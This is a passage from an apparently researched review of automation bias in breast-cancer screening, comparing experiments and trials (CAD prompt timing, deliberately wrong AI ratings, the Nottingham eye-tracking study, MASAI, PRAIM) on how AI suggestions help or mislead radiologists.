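| Correctly marked cancers missed | More | 11%, against 6% from the start |
| Cancers missed with a box in the wrong place | No clear difference | Fewer |
| Cancers missed with no box | No clear difference | No clear difference |
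| False alarms | 17%, against 30% from the start | No clear difference |

Letting the students choose whether to see the prompts worked badly for finding cancers, mainly because they asked for them on only 34% of images. They raised fewer false alarms partly because they never saw most of the false prompts. When they did ask, a false prompt misled them more often than when it was shown from the start.

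Showing the prompts after every first answer worked better, and Kunar recommends it for all clinics. The students took only about half a second to give their second answer. But the improvement came mainly from cancers for which the prompt was in the wrong place, and it is not clear why. Perhaps the students found the cancer before a prompt could distract them and stuck to their answer. Kunar thinks it more likely that they missed the cancer, then saw the prompt and trusted it. They only had to say whether a cancer was present, not where, so a student who changed their answer to yes because of a prompt on a harmless spot would still score a hit. If so, false prompts should also have caused more false alarms on healthy images, but they did not, which Kunar calls puzzling.

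The advantage of searching first may also depend on how poor the software was. Students who searched first missed five percentage points more of the correctly marked cancers, probably because they were reluctant to change an answer they had just given. This loss matters more when the software marks more cancers correctly. If the students' behaviour stayed the same, searching first would stop being an advantage once the software marked between 74% and 85% of cancers, depending on how Kunar's averages weight the three kinds. Early CAD was already at or above the top of that range, though people might respond differently to better prompts.

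Kunar also took the results as evidence against the worry that readers search less carefully when they know prompts are coming. The experiments did not test this, because every group expected prompts at some point. In an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, which Kunar cites, people who knew that prompts would follow covered less of the image on their first look than people who had no CAD. This is direct evidence for the bias that Nishikawa had conceded in sequential studies.

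The third option, in which the reader queries one spot at a time, has at least been tested with radiologists. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation on which readers could click on any area that worried them. If ImageChecker had found something there, the screen showed its outline and a score for how likely it was to be malignant. Readers could not display all the marks at once.

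Four screening radiologists and five other people with some skill at reading mammograms judged 120 cases with and without this help. Forty of the cases contained a cancer that the Dutch screening programme had missed, and the software had marked 33 of these cancers. The measure was the average share of cancers that readers located correctly while keeping their false-alarm rate at or below 10%.

| | Without CAD | With CAD on request | Scores combined by formula |
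| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Five other readers | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The improvement across all nine readers was statistically significant, and the average reading time barely changed (84.7 seconds per case without CAD and 85.9 with it). The four radiologists took about three seconds longer with CAD. The five other readers accounted for about four-fifths of the total gain, and one of the radiologists did worse with CAD. The study therefore provides much better evidence of the display's benefit for less expert readers than for radiologists.

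The last column shows the results when the researchers averaged each reader's own score for a spot with the software's score. For the radiologists, this did slightly better than letting them see the software's output and decide for themselves. Four people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the radiologists gave the software too little weight on the spots they had noticed.

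A third of these cases were cancers, so the study can't show how readers would use the display in ordinary screening. If readers query only what already looks suspicious, they will probably query less when they expect to find nothing. According to Kunar, Hupse and colleagues found this kind of display better than ordinary prompts for detecting masses in a direct comparison, but their set also had a higher share of cancers than ordinary screening, and their readers made limited use of the queries. Querying a spot is the most promising way to avoid extra misses on unmarked cancers, but the evidence that it does so when targets are rare comes from experiments in which students searched for a letter T.

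### Warnings from a person

The Dutch screening programme offers a way to check whether any of this is specific to machines. The technologists who take the X-rays look for abnormalities before the radiologists read the mammograms. If a technologist sees something suspicious, the radiologist gets an audible and visual alert.

*Added Value of Prereading Screening Mammograms for Breast Cancer by Radiologic Technologists* (Geertse, Setz-Pels and colleagues, 2022) reports a study that switched these alerts off in alternate months between September 2017 and May 2019. The radiologists were screening real patients in their normal work, so cancer was as rare as usual. In the months without alerts, the technologists' warnings could still lead to a recall, because every six weeks the staff reviewed all cases on which technologists and radiologists had disagreed. The study therefore compared giving warnings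 before the radiologist's decision with considering them some weeks after it.

| | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 56,305 | 53,291 |
| Recalled per 1,000 | 24.4 | 21.4 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 26.2% | 30.6% |

With the alerts on, radiologists recalled about three more women per 1,000 and found no more cancers. The number of healthy women recalled rose by about a fifth. The counts are consistent with a difference of up to about one cancer per 1,000 in either direction, so the alerts may have had a modest effect on detection. But CAD showed the same pattern in US clinics in 2007 and 2011, and here it appeared in a programme where two radiologists read each mammogram and recall very few women. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) puts the programme's recall rate at 2.3% in 2024.

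Tanya Geertse, who led the study, said in Diagnostic Imaging's *Prereading of screening mammograms by technologists may not improve interpretation* that extra information can make radiologists "more insecure". That would explain the additional recalls without assuming that radiologists place special trust in machines. Wrongly dismissing a colleague's warning may be just as uncomfortable as overruling software, because somebody else noticed the mistake.

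The study is less informative about missed cancers. It counted recalls and cancers found, which doesn't show whether radiologists with alerts switched on were more likely to miss cancers the technologist had not flagged. To find out, researchers would need to sort the cancers by whether the technologist had flagged them, and follow the women long enough to find the cancers everyone missed.

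## When current AI gives readers wrong suggestions

The City group's experiments used software that is now obsolete. Better software makes fewer mistakes, but it also gives readers more reason to trust it when it is wrong.

The deep-learning system that Mayo and colleagues tested left 48% of cancer-free mammograms unmarked, compared with 17% for ImageChecker. If both systems mark 90% of cancers, an unmarked mammogram lowers the odds of cancer by about 40% with ImageChecker and by almost 80% with the newer system. Readers who find an unmarked mammogram more reassuring with the newer system are reasoning correctly, but they are probably also less likely to catch the cancers it misses.

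Current AI also gives readers more information than CAD, which marked places on the image and left the reader to judge them. Many current systems also rate the whole mammogram, and several experimenters have tested what happens when that rating is wrong. They used the BI-RADS scale (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), which radiologists use in their own reports, or a similar scale. BI-RADS runs from 1 (normal) through 3 (probably benign) to 5 (almost certainly cancer).

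### Wrong ratings of the whole mammogram

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggested categories themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

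| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced group's bias towards it was more than three times that of the very experienced group.

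The two columns refer to different mammograms, so the gap between them combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from right ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own (an invented figure), wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. Some of the errors would also have made no difference to a patient, such as rating a 5 as a 4, because the woman normally has a biopsy either way.

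Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' answers had no consequences. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong category can sway radiologists at every level, but it can't show how often this happens in a clinic.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment, reported in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, in which they asked 92 radiologists to rate each breast on 15 mammograms. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong by one or two categories. The radiologists' ratings were correct 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

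The radiologists had to click a button to see the suggestion, and did so for 84% of the mammograms. They were right 65% of the time when they looked and 61% when they didn't. This suggests that the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones nearly cancelled out, much as in Taylor's trial of CAD, although the comparison isn't a fair one because the radiologists chose when to look. They might have done better to copy the suggestions, which were correct 73% of the time.

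Suggestions that were too low seemed to mislead the readers more than suggestions that were too high. When the suggestion was too low, 73% of their ratings were also too low, and when it was too high, 58% were also too high. But there were only four suggestions of each kind, and the whole difference could be due to one of the high ones, which had little apparent effect.

More than half of these readers interpreted fewer than ten mammograms a week, so they were not screening specialists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a 2026 experiment with six breast radiologists, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Each radiologist read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first unaided, then with AI recommendations, and then with recommendations and heatmaps, which are coloured overlays showing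 the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. The recommendations came from a real system, but the researchers had secretly changed 30% of them by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible.

In half of the altered cases, the radiologist saw the recommendation before deciding, and followed it 65 times out of 180 (36%). In the other half, the radiologist decided first, then saw the recommendation and changed a correct answer to match it 61 times out of 180 (34%). When the recommendation came first, the most experienced readers followed altered recommendations less often than the least experienced (30% compared with 42%). With heatmaps, both overall rates fell to between 17% and 18%, although by then the readers had seen every mammogram twice.

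Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had found no such benefit when they randomly assigned some radiologists to see heatmaps and others not. A senior radiologist, not a real AI system, had drawn those heatmaps, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other. But random assignment is the better test. Showing some participants videos about the strengths or the pitfalls of AI made no significant difference either. Kunar and Watson's warnings to students had been similarly disappointing when cancers were uncommon.

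Pesapane's result weakens the hope that the approved order for CAD will protect readers from current AI. Deciding first should at least ensure that the reader searches the image, but it did not stop these readers from abandoning a correct answer afterwards. The 34% may be the more worrying of the two figures, because the readers who decided first had already given the right answer, whereas some of those who saw a wrong recommendation first would have chosen that category anyway.

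Pesapane nevertheless calls a first reading without the AI "the cheapest available protection against anchoring" in his commentary for residents, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* That may be true if readers would otherwise never search properly, but his own experiment gives little reason to think that a first reading is enough. The experiment can't settle how much protection it would offer in ordinary screening, because there were only six readers, half of the mammograms showed cancer, and nearly a third of the recommendations were wrong.

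These effects may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers said it came from an AI system or a human expert. This is consistent with the Dutch study, in which technologists' alerts led radiologists to recall more women without finding more cancers.

### Cancers that the AI missed

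In all three experiments the researchers made up the errors, but a University of Nottingham study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used real ones. It tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, whose median experience was 14 years. They used a commercial system from Lunit that marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. The system displayed every region that scored 10 or more.

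The researchers chose 60 mammograms based on biopsy results or three years of follow-up. The AI had correctly marked 26 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy women. The readers judged all 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later, while a camera tracked their eyes. The table shows the median reader's results, with case counts calculated from the percentages.

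| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalled, of the 14 cancers the AI missed | 10 (71%) | 5 or 6 (39%) |
| Cleared, of the 14 healthy women the AI wrongly marked | 3 (21%) | 5 or 6 (39%) |

When the AI missed a cancer, readers did much worse with it than without it. They did better with it when it marked a healthy woman's mammogram, so the false marks apparently did not mislead them. Both differences were statistically significant.

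The first row shows the pattern that Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2004, but with current software and the same readers in both conditions. The drop is far larger than the seven points in Taplin's study. One reason may be that these cancers were easier to see. The Nottingham readers found 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they read unaided, whereas Taplin's readers found only 37% of the unmarked cancers without CAD and so had fewer detections to lose.

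Still, the size of the drop should be interpreted with some caution, because readers recalled fewer women with the AI than without it in both rows of the table. The AI may have made them less willing to recall women in general, or they may have been less willing in the second session regardless of the AI. The unaided session always came first, so the study design can't separate these explanations. Memory of the cases is a less likely explanation, since it should have helped readers in the second session.

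By a rough calculation, a general shift could explain about 20 points of the 32-point drop in sensitivity. Among the wrongly marked healthy women, the odds of a recall fell by a factor of about 2.4. If the odds had fallen by the same factor for the 14 missed cancers, sensitivity would have dropped from 71% to about 51%, leaving 12 points as the effect of the missing marks. The calculation treats medians as averages and assumes that the false marks themselves changed nothing, so 12 points is not a reliable estimate of that effect, though 32 points probably isn't either.

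Eye-tracking offers another check on whether readers had merely become stricter or quicker in the second session. If they had, one might expect their gaze to change on all the cases. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that readers' gaze changed only when the AI's suggestions were false. But when the AI marks nothing, its output looks the same for a missed cancer as for a healthy breast, so it should affect the reader's search in the same way. The set had only six healthy women whom the AI left unmarked, too few to show whether the effect was the same.

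The changes in gaze were also small. For the missed cancers, the readers' fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 a second, or from about 12 to 11 over a 25-second reading. The researchers attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort, but it is hard to see how one fixation fewer could account for four or five more missed cancers out of 14, unless most of the change was at the cancer itself. Readers may instead have noticed the cancer and decided that an unmarked area was probably harmless, as the City group's observers had seen with CAD.

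Fixations also became shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, when readers looked at mammograms of healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* links this change to the missed cancers instead, but the researchers' abstract and Hall's account both link it to the false marks. The researchers interpret the change as a quicker and more superficial review of those marks, but a difference of 0.02 seconds is weak evidence for any interpretation.

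### Why false marks did less harm

A reader can quickly check a mark by looking at the spot, and can dismiss it if it shows a lymph node or a fold of normal tissue. To check whether the software has failed to mark something, the reader has to search the whole image as carefully as if there were no software. This is why software that marks places tends to cause omission errors, provided its users are competent to judge what it marks.

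A suggested category for the whole mammogram is harder to check, whether it is too high or too low. Sánchez argues that checking software's conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. A doubtful shadow could reasonably be a 3 or a 4, and the reader can't prove the suggestion wrong by seeing that a particular spot is harmless. A category that is too high can therefore cause a commission error, such as an unnecessary biopsy, and one that is too low can cause an omission error. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found that radiologists followed wrong categories in both directions.

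Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis. None of these experiments gave the same readers the same errors in both forms, and they differed in many other ways, including the readers' experience and how each study defined a mistake. Some support comes from *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), in which radiology residents explained their own decisions. Residents who changed a category after seeing AI output sometimes did so because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust. A highlighted spot can prompt readers to look at the image again, while a level of suspicion may only make them more confident.

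The Nottingham result doesn't fit this distinction neatly, because Lunit's marks come with scores. AuntMinnie describes one healthy woman whose mammogram had three marks, two with a score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something on her mammogram for recall without the AI, and only two did with it. Those marks count as a false alarm in the study, but a reader could easily take such low scores as reassurance. If most of the 14 wrongly marked women had low scores, the readers who cleared more of them with the AI were following it rather than resisting it, as they were when it missed a cancer.

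The results also don't show that these readers handled the marked cases well. Hall's summary describes their specificity as good, but even with the AI they recalled about 60% of the healthy women it had wrongly marked, compared with nearly 80% without it. These women's images looked suspicious to both people and software.

Less experienced readers may not dismiss false marks so easily. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI marks. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark. The readers were instructed to look at the AI's marks first, and they rated each artery segment from "certainly not present" to "certainly present".

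| Falsely marked spots rated "certainly not present" | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three inexperienced readers | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Three moderately experienced readers | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Three very experienced readers | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The inexperienced readers also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 spots, up from nine. A mark is easy to check only for someone who knows what the harmless version looks like, and these readers apparently couldn't tell a harmless loop of artery from an aneurysm confidently enough to overrule the mark.

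Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked spot for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Many readers trusted that the makers had designed the software to catch nearly everything, and worried little about what it might miss. Every scan in the study had at least one mark, so the study could not show how much that trust would hurt their reading of an unmarked scan.

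The Nottingham researchers recommend that AI developers prioritise avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. They also advise against increasing the number of marks, because cases with more marks took longer to read. The median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. These two aims conflict for any given system, and only a better system can achieve both.

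Early CAD already had a low cut-off, and recall rates rose in the 2007 and 2011 studies even though readers dismissed nearly all the false marks. An experiment with 14 wrongly marked women can show that readers often overrule a false mark, but not what happens after they have seen thousands of them.

Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, raised a different concern in an editorial on the Nottingham study. Readers who are used to good AI may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes the AI worse. This concern is plausible because many of the City group's readers seem to have overlooked such a decline. Clauser recommends that each clinic regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients, which would reveal a decline without relying on readers to notice it.

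### When the AI is mostly right

The Nottingham study was designed to find errors. A similar eye-tracking study with a more typical mix of right and wrong suggestions had a much better result. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, 75 of whom had breast cancer, with and without AI. The system assigned each mammogram a risk category and marked and scored suspicious regions, so readers got both kinds of suggestion.

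HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* (2025) reports that the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) reports no evidence of a difference in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time. Both results can be true because the curve reflects how suspicious each mammogram seemed, while sensitivity and specificity count only whether the reader would recall the woman. A study with 12 readers can also easily miss a modest change in sensitivity or specificity.

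With AI, the radiologists spent longer looking at the areas that contained cancer. Their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast's area, compared with 11.1% without it. Gommers thought that low scores reassured the readers and let them move quickly through normal cases, while high scores prompted a second, more careful look.

The Nottingham researchers describe very similar behaviour as a sign of automation bias. Readers search less where the AI finds nothing, which saves effort and sharpens attention when the AI is right but can make them miss a cancer when it is wrong. A narrower search is therefore not a fault in itself. Marks also don't always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small study of chest X-rays, readers who saw boxes around suspicious spots found the abnormality sooner but took longer overall and looked at more of the lungs.

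Gommers acknowledged that relying too much on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers, but thought the risk was relatively low because current AI performs about as well as radiologists. Pesapane is more concerned. In the commentary, he compares the Nottingham study with another from the same month, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. He attributes the difference to the human reader rather than the algorithm. A simpler explanation is that the 39% in Nottingham refers only to cancers the AI missed, while a detection rate counts all cancers, most of which a good system marks.

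If AI misses one cancer in ten and readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by the full 32 points, overall sensitivity falls by about three points. A gain of about four points on the other cancers would more than make up for that. In the Nottingham set, the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers, so the same 32-point fall would lower overall sensitivity by about 11 points. The loss per missed cancer could be larger in real screening, where readers expect to find nothing, as it was for Drew's students when targets were rare. But AI errors would be rarer too, and in a large Swedish trial under ordinary screening conditions, readers with AI support found more cancers than readers without it.

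## The Swedish trial in which AI support found more cancers

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial is the main evidence against a general claim that machine flags don't help the people who check them. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or reading with AI support. With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers, recalled almost the same number of healthy women and did 44% fewer readings. No large study of CAD had produced a similar result.

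### One reader or two

Kristina Lång, a radiologist at Lund University, led the trial at four screening sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that after a technologist had taken the images, the hospital's archive assigned them at random to one of the two groups. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

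In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the AI group, a deep-learning system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many people would read it. The table shows the scheme and the results for about the first 40,000 women in the AI group, excluding 306 whose mammograms the software failed to score.

| Risk score | Women | Readers | Marks available | Recalled | Cancers found |
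| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | No | 259 | 6 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 181 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 416 | 208 |

Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they read the mammogram without the AI's marks and turned the marks on only at the end, before deciding whether to recall the woman or refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. The AI could not recall or clear anyone, but it labeled about 1% of mammograms as extra high risk. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 39% of them.

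The marks therefore appeared in the order approved for CAD, but the scores did not. Lång's group chose this design "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms if they knew a mammogram was low risk, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew it was high risk.

### More cancers from fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers and recalls for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one.

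| | Double reading | AI support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Healthy women recalled | 765 | 772 |
| Readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Both figures are lower than the US ones partly because the Swedish researchers counted missed cancers for up to two years instead of one.

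The trial's main purpose was to check that AI support would not cause many more interval cancers. Because AI support could save so much work, the researchers would accept an increase of up to 20%, a limit known as the non-inferiority margin. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support therefore narrowly passed the test, but the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Allegretto wrote in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that AI "reduces interval cancer diagnosis by 12%", which overstates the result.

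The interim report on the first 80,000 women already showed that radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group. Lång's team did not time the readings, but they estimated that at 50 mammograms an hour, the reduction would save 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the women in their group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet 420 have been found in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance may explain some of that gap. The rest are probably slow-growing cancers not yet found in the control group, as in Nishikawa's example of the town, and perhaps some overdiagnosed ones. If the control group also had about 420 cancers, double reading found only about 63% of them. The sensitivity figures may therefore understate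 how many more cancers radiologists found with AI, but the small drop in interval cancers leaves it uncertain how much the women benefited.

The extra cancers look more worth finding than those in Fenton's 2007 study, where DCIS became more common and invasive cancer did not. In MASAI, radiologists with AI found 53 more invasive cancers and 23 more cancers still confined to the ducts or lobules. They found 58 more invasive tumours of 20 millimetres or less, but did not find more DCIS of the lowest grade, the kind most likely to be overdiagnosed.

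### What produced the gain

The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Better software must account for some of the improvement. In the interim analysis, radiologists found cancer in 136 of the 490 women (28%) whom the AI had labelled extra high risk, whereas only about one in 400 early CAD prompts marked a cancer.

The trial also shifted radiologists' effort toward the women with cancer. Only 7% of women in the AI group got a second reader, but those women had 85% of the cancers that the radiologists found. Sorting the mammograms also changed how often radiologists could expect to see cancer. They found it in one in 14 women with the top score, compared with one in 200 women in the control group. Because of the low-prevalence effect, the sorting might have raised detection even if the radiologists had never seen a mark.

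MASAI did not isolate the effect of the marks and scores on the reader, because no group had sorted mammograms without marks, or marks without sorting. Like CADET II, it also had no group in which a single reader worked without AI. A clinic that bought the software for its marks and changed nothing else could not count on getting the Swedish result.

*Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) reports that Amy Patel, a radiologist at the University of Kansas, doubted for a similar reason that the result would carry over to single readers in the United States. She also asked how less experienced readers would do. Sixteen radiologists did all the reading in MASAI, and most read more than 5,000 mammograms a year.

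### Results from other countries

PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, was more than four times as large as MASAI but is weaker evidence. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women, whose mammograms were read by 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each decided for that mammogram whether to use software from the company Vara. The software tagged 57% of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist using it cleared one of the most suspicious 1.5%, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

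When at least one of the two radiologists used the software, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did. They recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3).

These figures depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI software for mammograms tagged as normal and went back to their usual software for the rest, which the researchers had not expected. Without the adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4 per 1,000. The adjustment doubled the gain in detection and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The correction seems reasonable, and several alternative methods gave similar answers, but I would put much more weight on random assignment.

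The increase was also clearest for DCIS (1.4 per 1,000 against 0.8). The rates for invasive cancer were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that chance could explain.

A Spanish study of 31,301 women went further than MASAI, because nobody read the mammograms that the AI scored as low risk. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this cut the workload by 64% compared with ordinary double reading and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. The recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. Allegretto calls that rate non-inferior, but according to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026), it was not.

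Two studies come closer to the original question about CAD, whether software helps a reader who works alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cites a prospective study in Korea's national programme, where single readers found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that detection by general radiologists in the United States rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 with AI, and their recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%. Breast specialists' detection rate did not change significantly. Some of the American gain may be due to specialists, who took a second look at suspicious mammograms that the first reader had cleared. The American study's lead author works for the software's maker.

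### Flags in Aberdeen and Derby

Two British evaluations withheld the AI's output from readers until they had finished reading the mammograms. The results show what the software can add before it affects how people read.

In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran a system called Mia on the mammograms of 10,889 women in Aberdeen. It flagged 1,345 women whom the routine double reading had cleared. Readers reviewed these flags, most in under 30 seconds each, and recalled 55 women. They found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 from routine reading. That is one extra cancer for every 122 flags, compared with one per 2,000 flags at best for early CAD.

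AuntMinnieEurope reported on a similar exercise in Derby, where Shama Puri and two fellow radiologists ran an AI system silently on 9,547 cases between December 2023 and March 2024. The AI would have recalled 13.6% of the women, compared with 3.2% for the human readers. Reviewers looked at 1,135 cases only the AI had flagged, recalled one woman and found no cancer. The AI also missed eight of the 91 cancers the readers had found, and Puri's group judged it "not safe to be used in clinical practice".

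The count of eight missed cancers favors the readers over the system, because all 91 cancers counted were ones that the readers had found. In earlier studies of the software that MASAI used, 10 to 13% of the cancers found at screening scored below 10. A system that misses 9% can still be useful if people read the mammograms it clears.

The flags that led to no cancer diagnoses are a stronger objection. At Aberdeen's rate, 1,135 flags should have led to the discovery of about nine cancers. The software in Derby may have been worse at finding cancers that people overlook. The Derby reviewers may also have dismissed some correct flags, since they recalled fewer than one in 1,000 of the women they reviewed, compared with one in 24 in Aberdeen. Only follow-up of the women can show whether any of the dismissed flags were correct.

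Software can also behave differently in a new clinic. When researchers tried Google's system at 12 British sites, the data had shifted enough to require a new threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

### Cancers with a low score

Lång's group concluded in the interim report that the scores and marks did not seem to have caused harmful automation bias, because false alarms had not increased. That is evidence only against commission errors, and it does not show whether radiologists missed cancers because the score was low.

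Three-quarters of the women in the AI group had low scores. One radiologist read each of their mammograms instead of two, knowing the score but seeing no marks from the AI. In the interim analysis, radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 such women. Either the AI gave very few cancers a low score, or the radiologists missed many of the cancers that got one. The team could not use the control group to settle this at the time, because no AI had scored its mammograms. In early 2026, Lång told Allegretto that the team was running the same AI on the control group's mammograms, to compare how radiologists in the two groups had performed on mammograms with low and high scores. The team was also reviewing the interval cancers to find out which had been visible.

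Invasive lobular cancer, which can be subtle on a mammogram, may be worth checking first. Radiologists found more cancers overall with AI, but they found 31 invasive lobular cancers with it and 40 without. That difference could be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that does not support the idea that AI gives lobular cancers lower scores.

PRAIM already allows a rough version of the comparison, because its software assessed every mammogram whether or not the radiologists saw the result.

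| Mammograms tagged as normal | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

At the rate found without AI, the radiologists with AI would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 15. Even if the gap is real, the tag may not have caused it. Radiologists with AI recalled slightly more of these women, though reassurance from the tag would be expected to make them recall fewer. The two groups of mammograms may also have differed, because the radiologists chose when to use the software. On the other hand, radiologists with AI read the tagged mammograms in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert.

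Suppose the tags did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers. In the same group, radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting an alert. They might have found some of those without the alert, because a second radiologist also read each mammogram, and because a reader who expects an alert may take less care at first. Still, the benefit would be many times larger than the harm.

MASAI's overall gain could hide a similar loss. If 10 to 13% of the 262 cancers in the control group (about 26 to 34) would have scored below 10, and AI support made radiologists miss half of such low-scoring cancers, the gain of 76 would consist of about 90 extra cancers found and 15 lost. Women whose cancers had low scores would then have been better off with two unaided readers, even though more cancers were found overall.

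This is why MASAI does not contradict the experiments in which readers did worse on cancers that the AI had missed. The software has improved a lot since 2007, but researchers still know little about how often a low score or a missing mark leads readers to miss a cancer in ordinary screening.

The balance could also change as radiologists get used to the software. The gain in detection was 20% in MASAI's interim report and 29% over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to trust the AI as they saw its flags confirmed, though the increase could be chance. Lång and colleagues had warned that evidence of safety might eventually lead to over-reliance. Both could be right, since radiologists who learn to trust high scores will probably trust low ones too.

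## Experiments with cues to military targets

Experiments on machine cues to military targets are far smaller than MASAI and use simulations. A cue is an arrow, frame or icon that marks a possible target, much as a prompt in mammography marks a possible cancer. Because the experimenters place the targets, they have the ground truth, which is hard to get on a battlefield.

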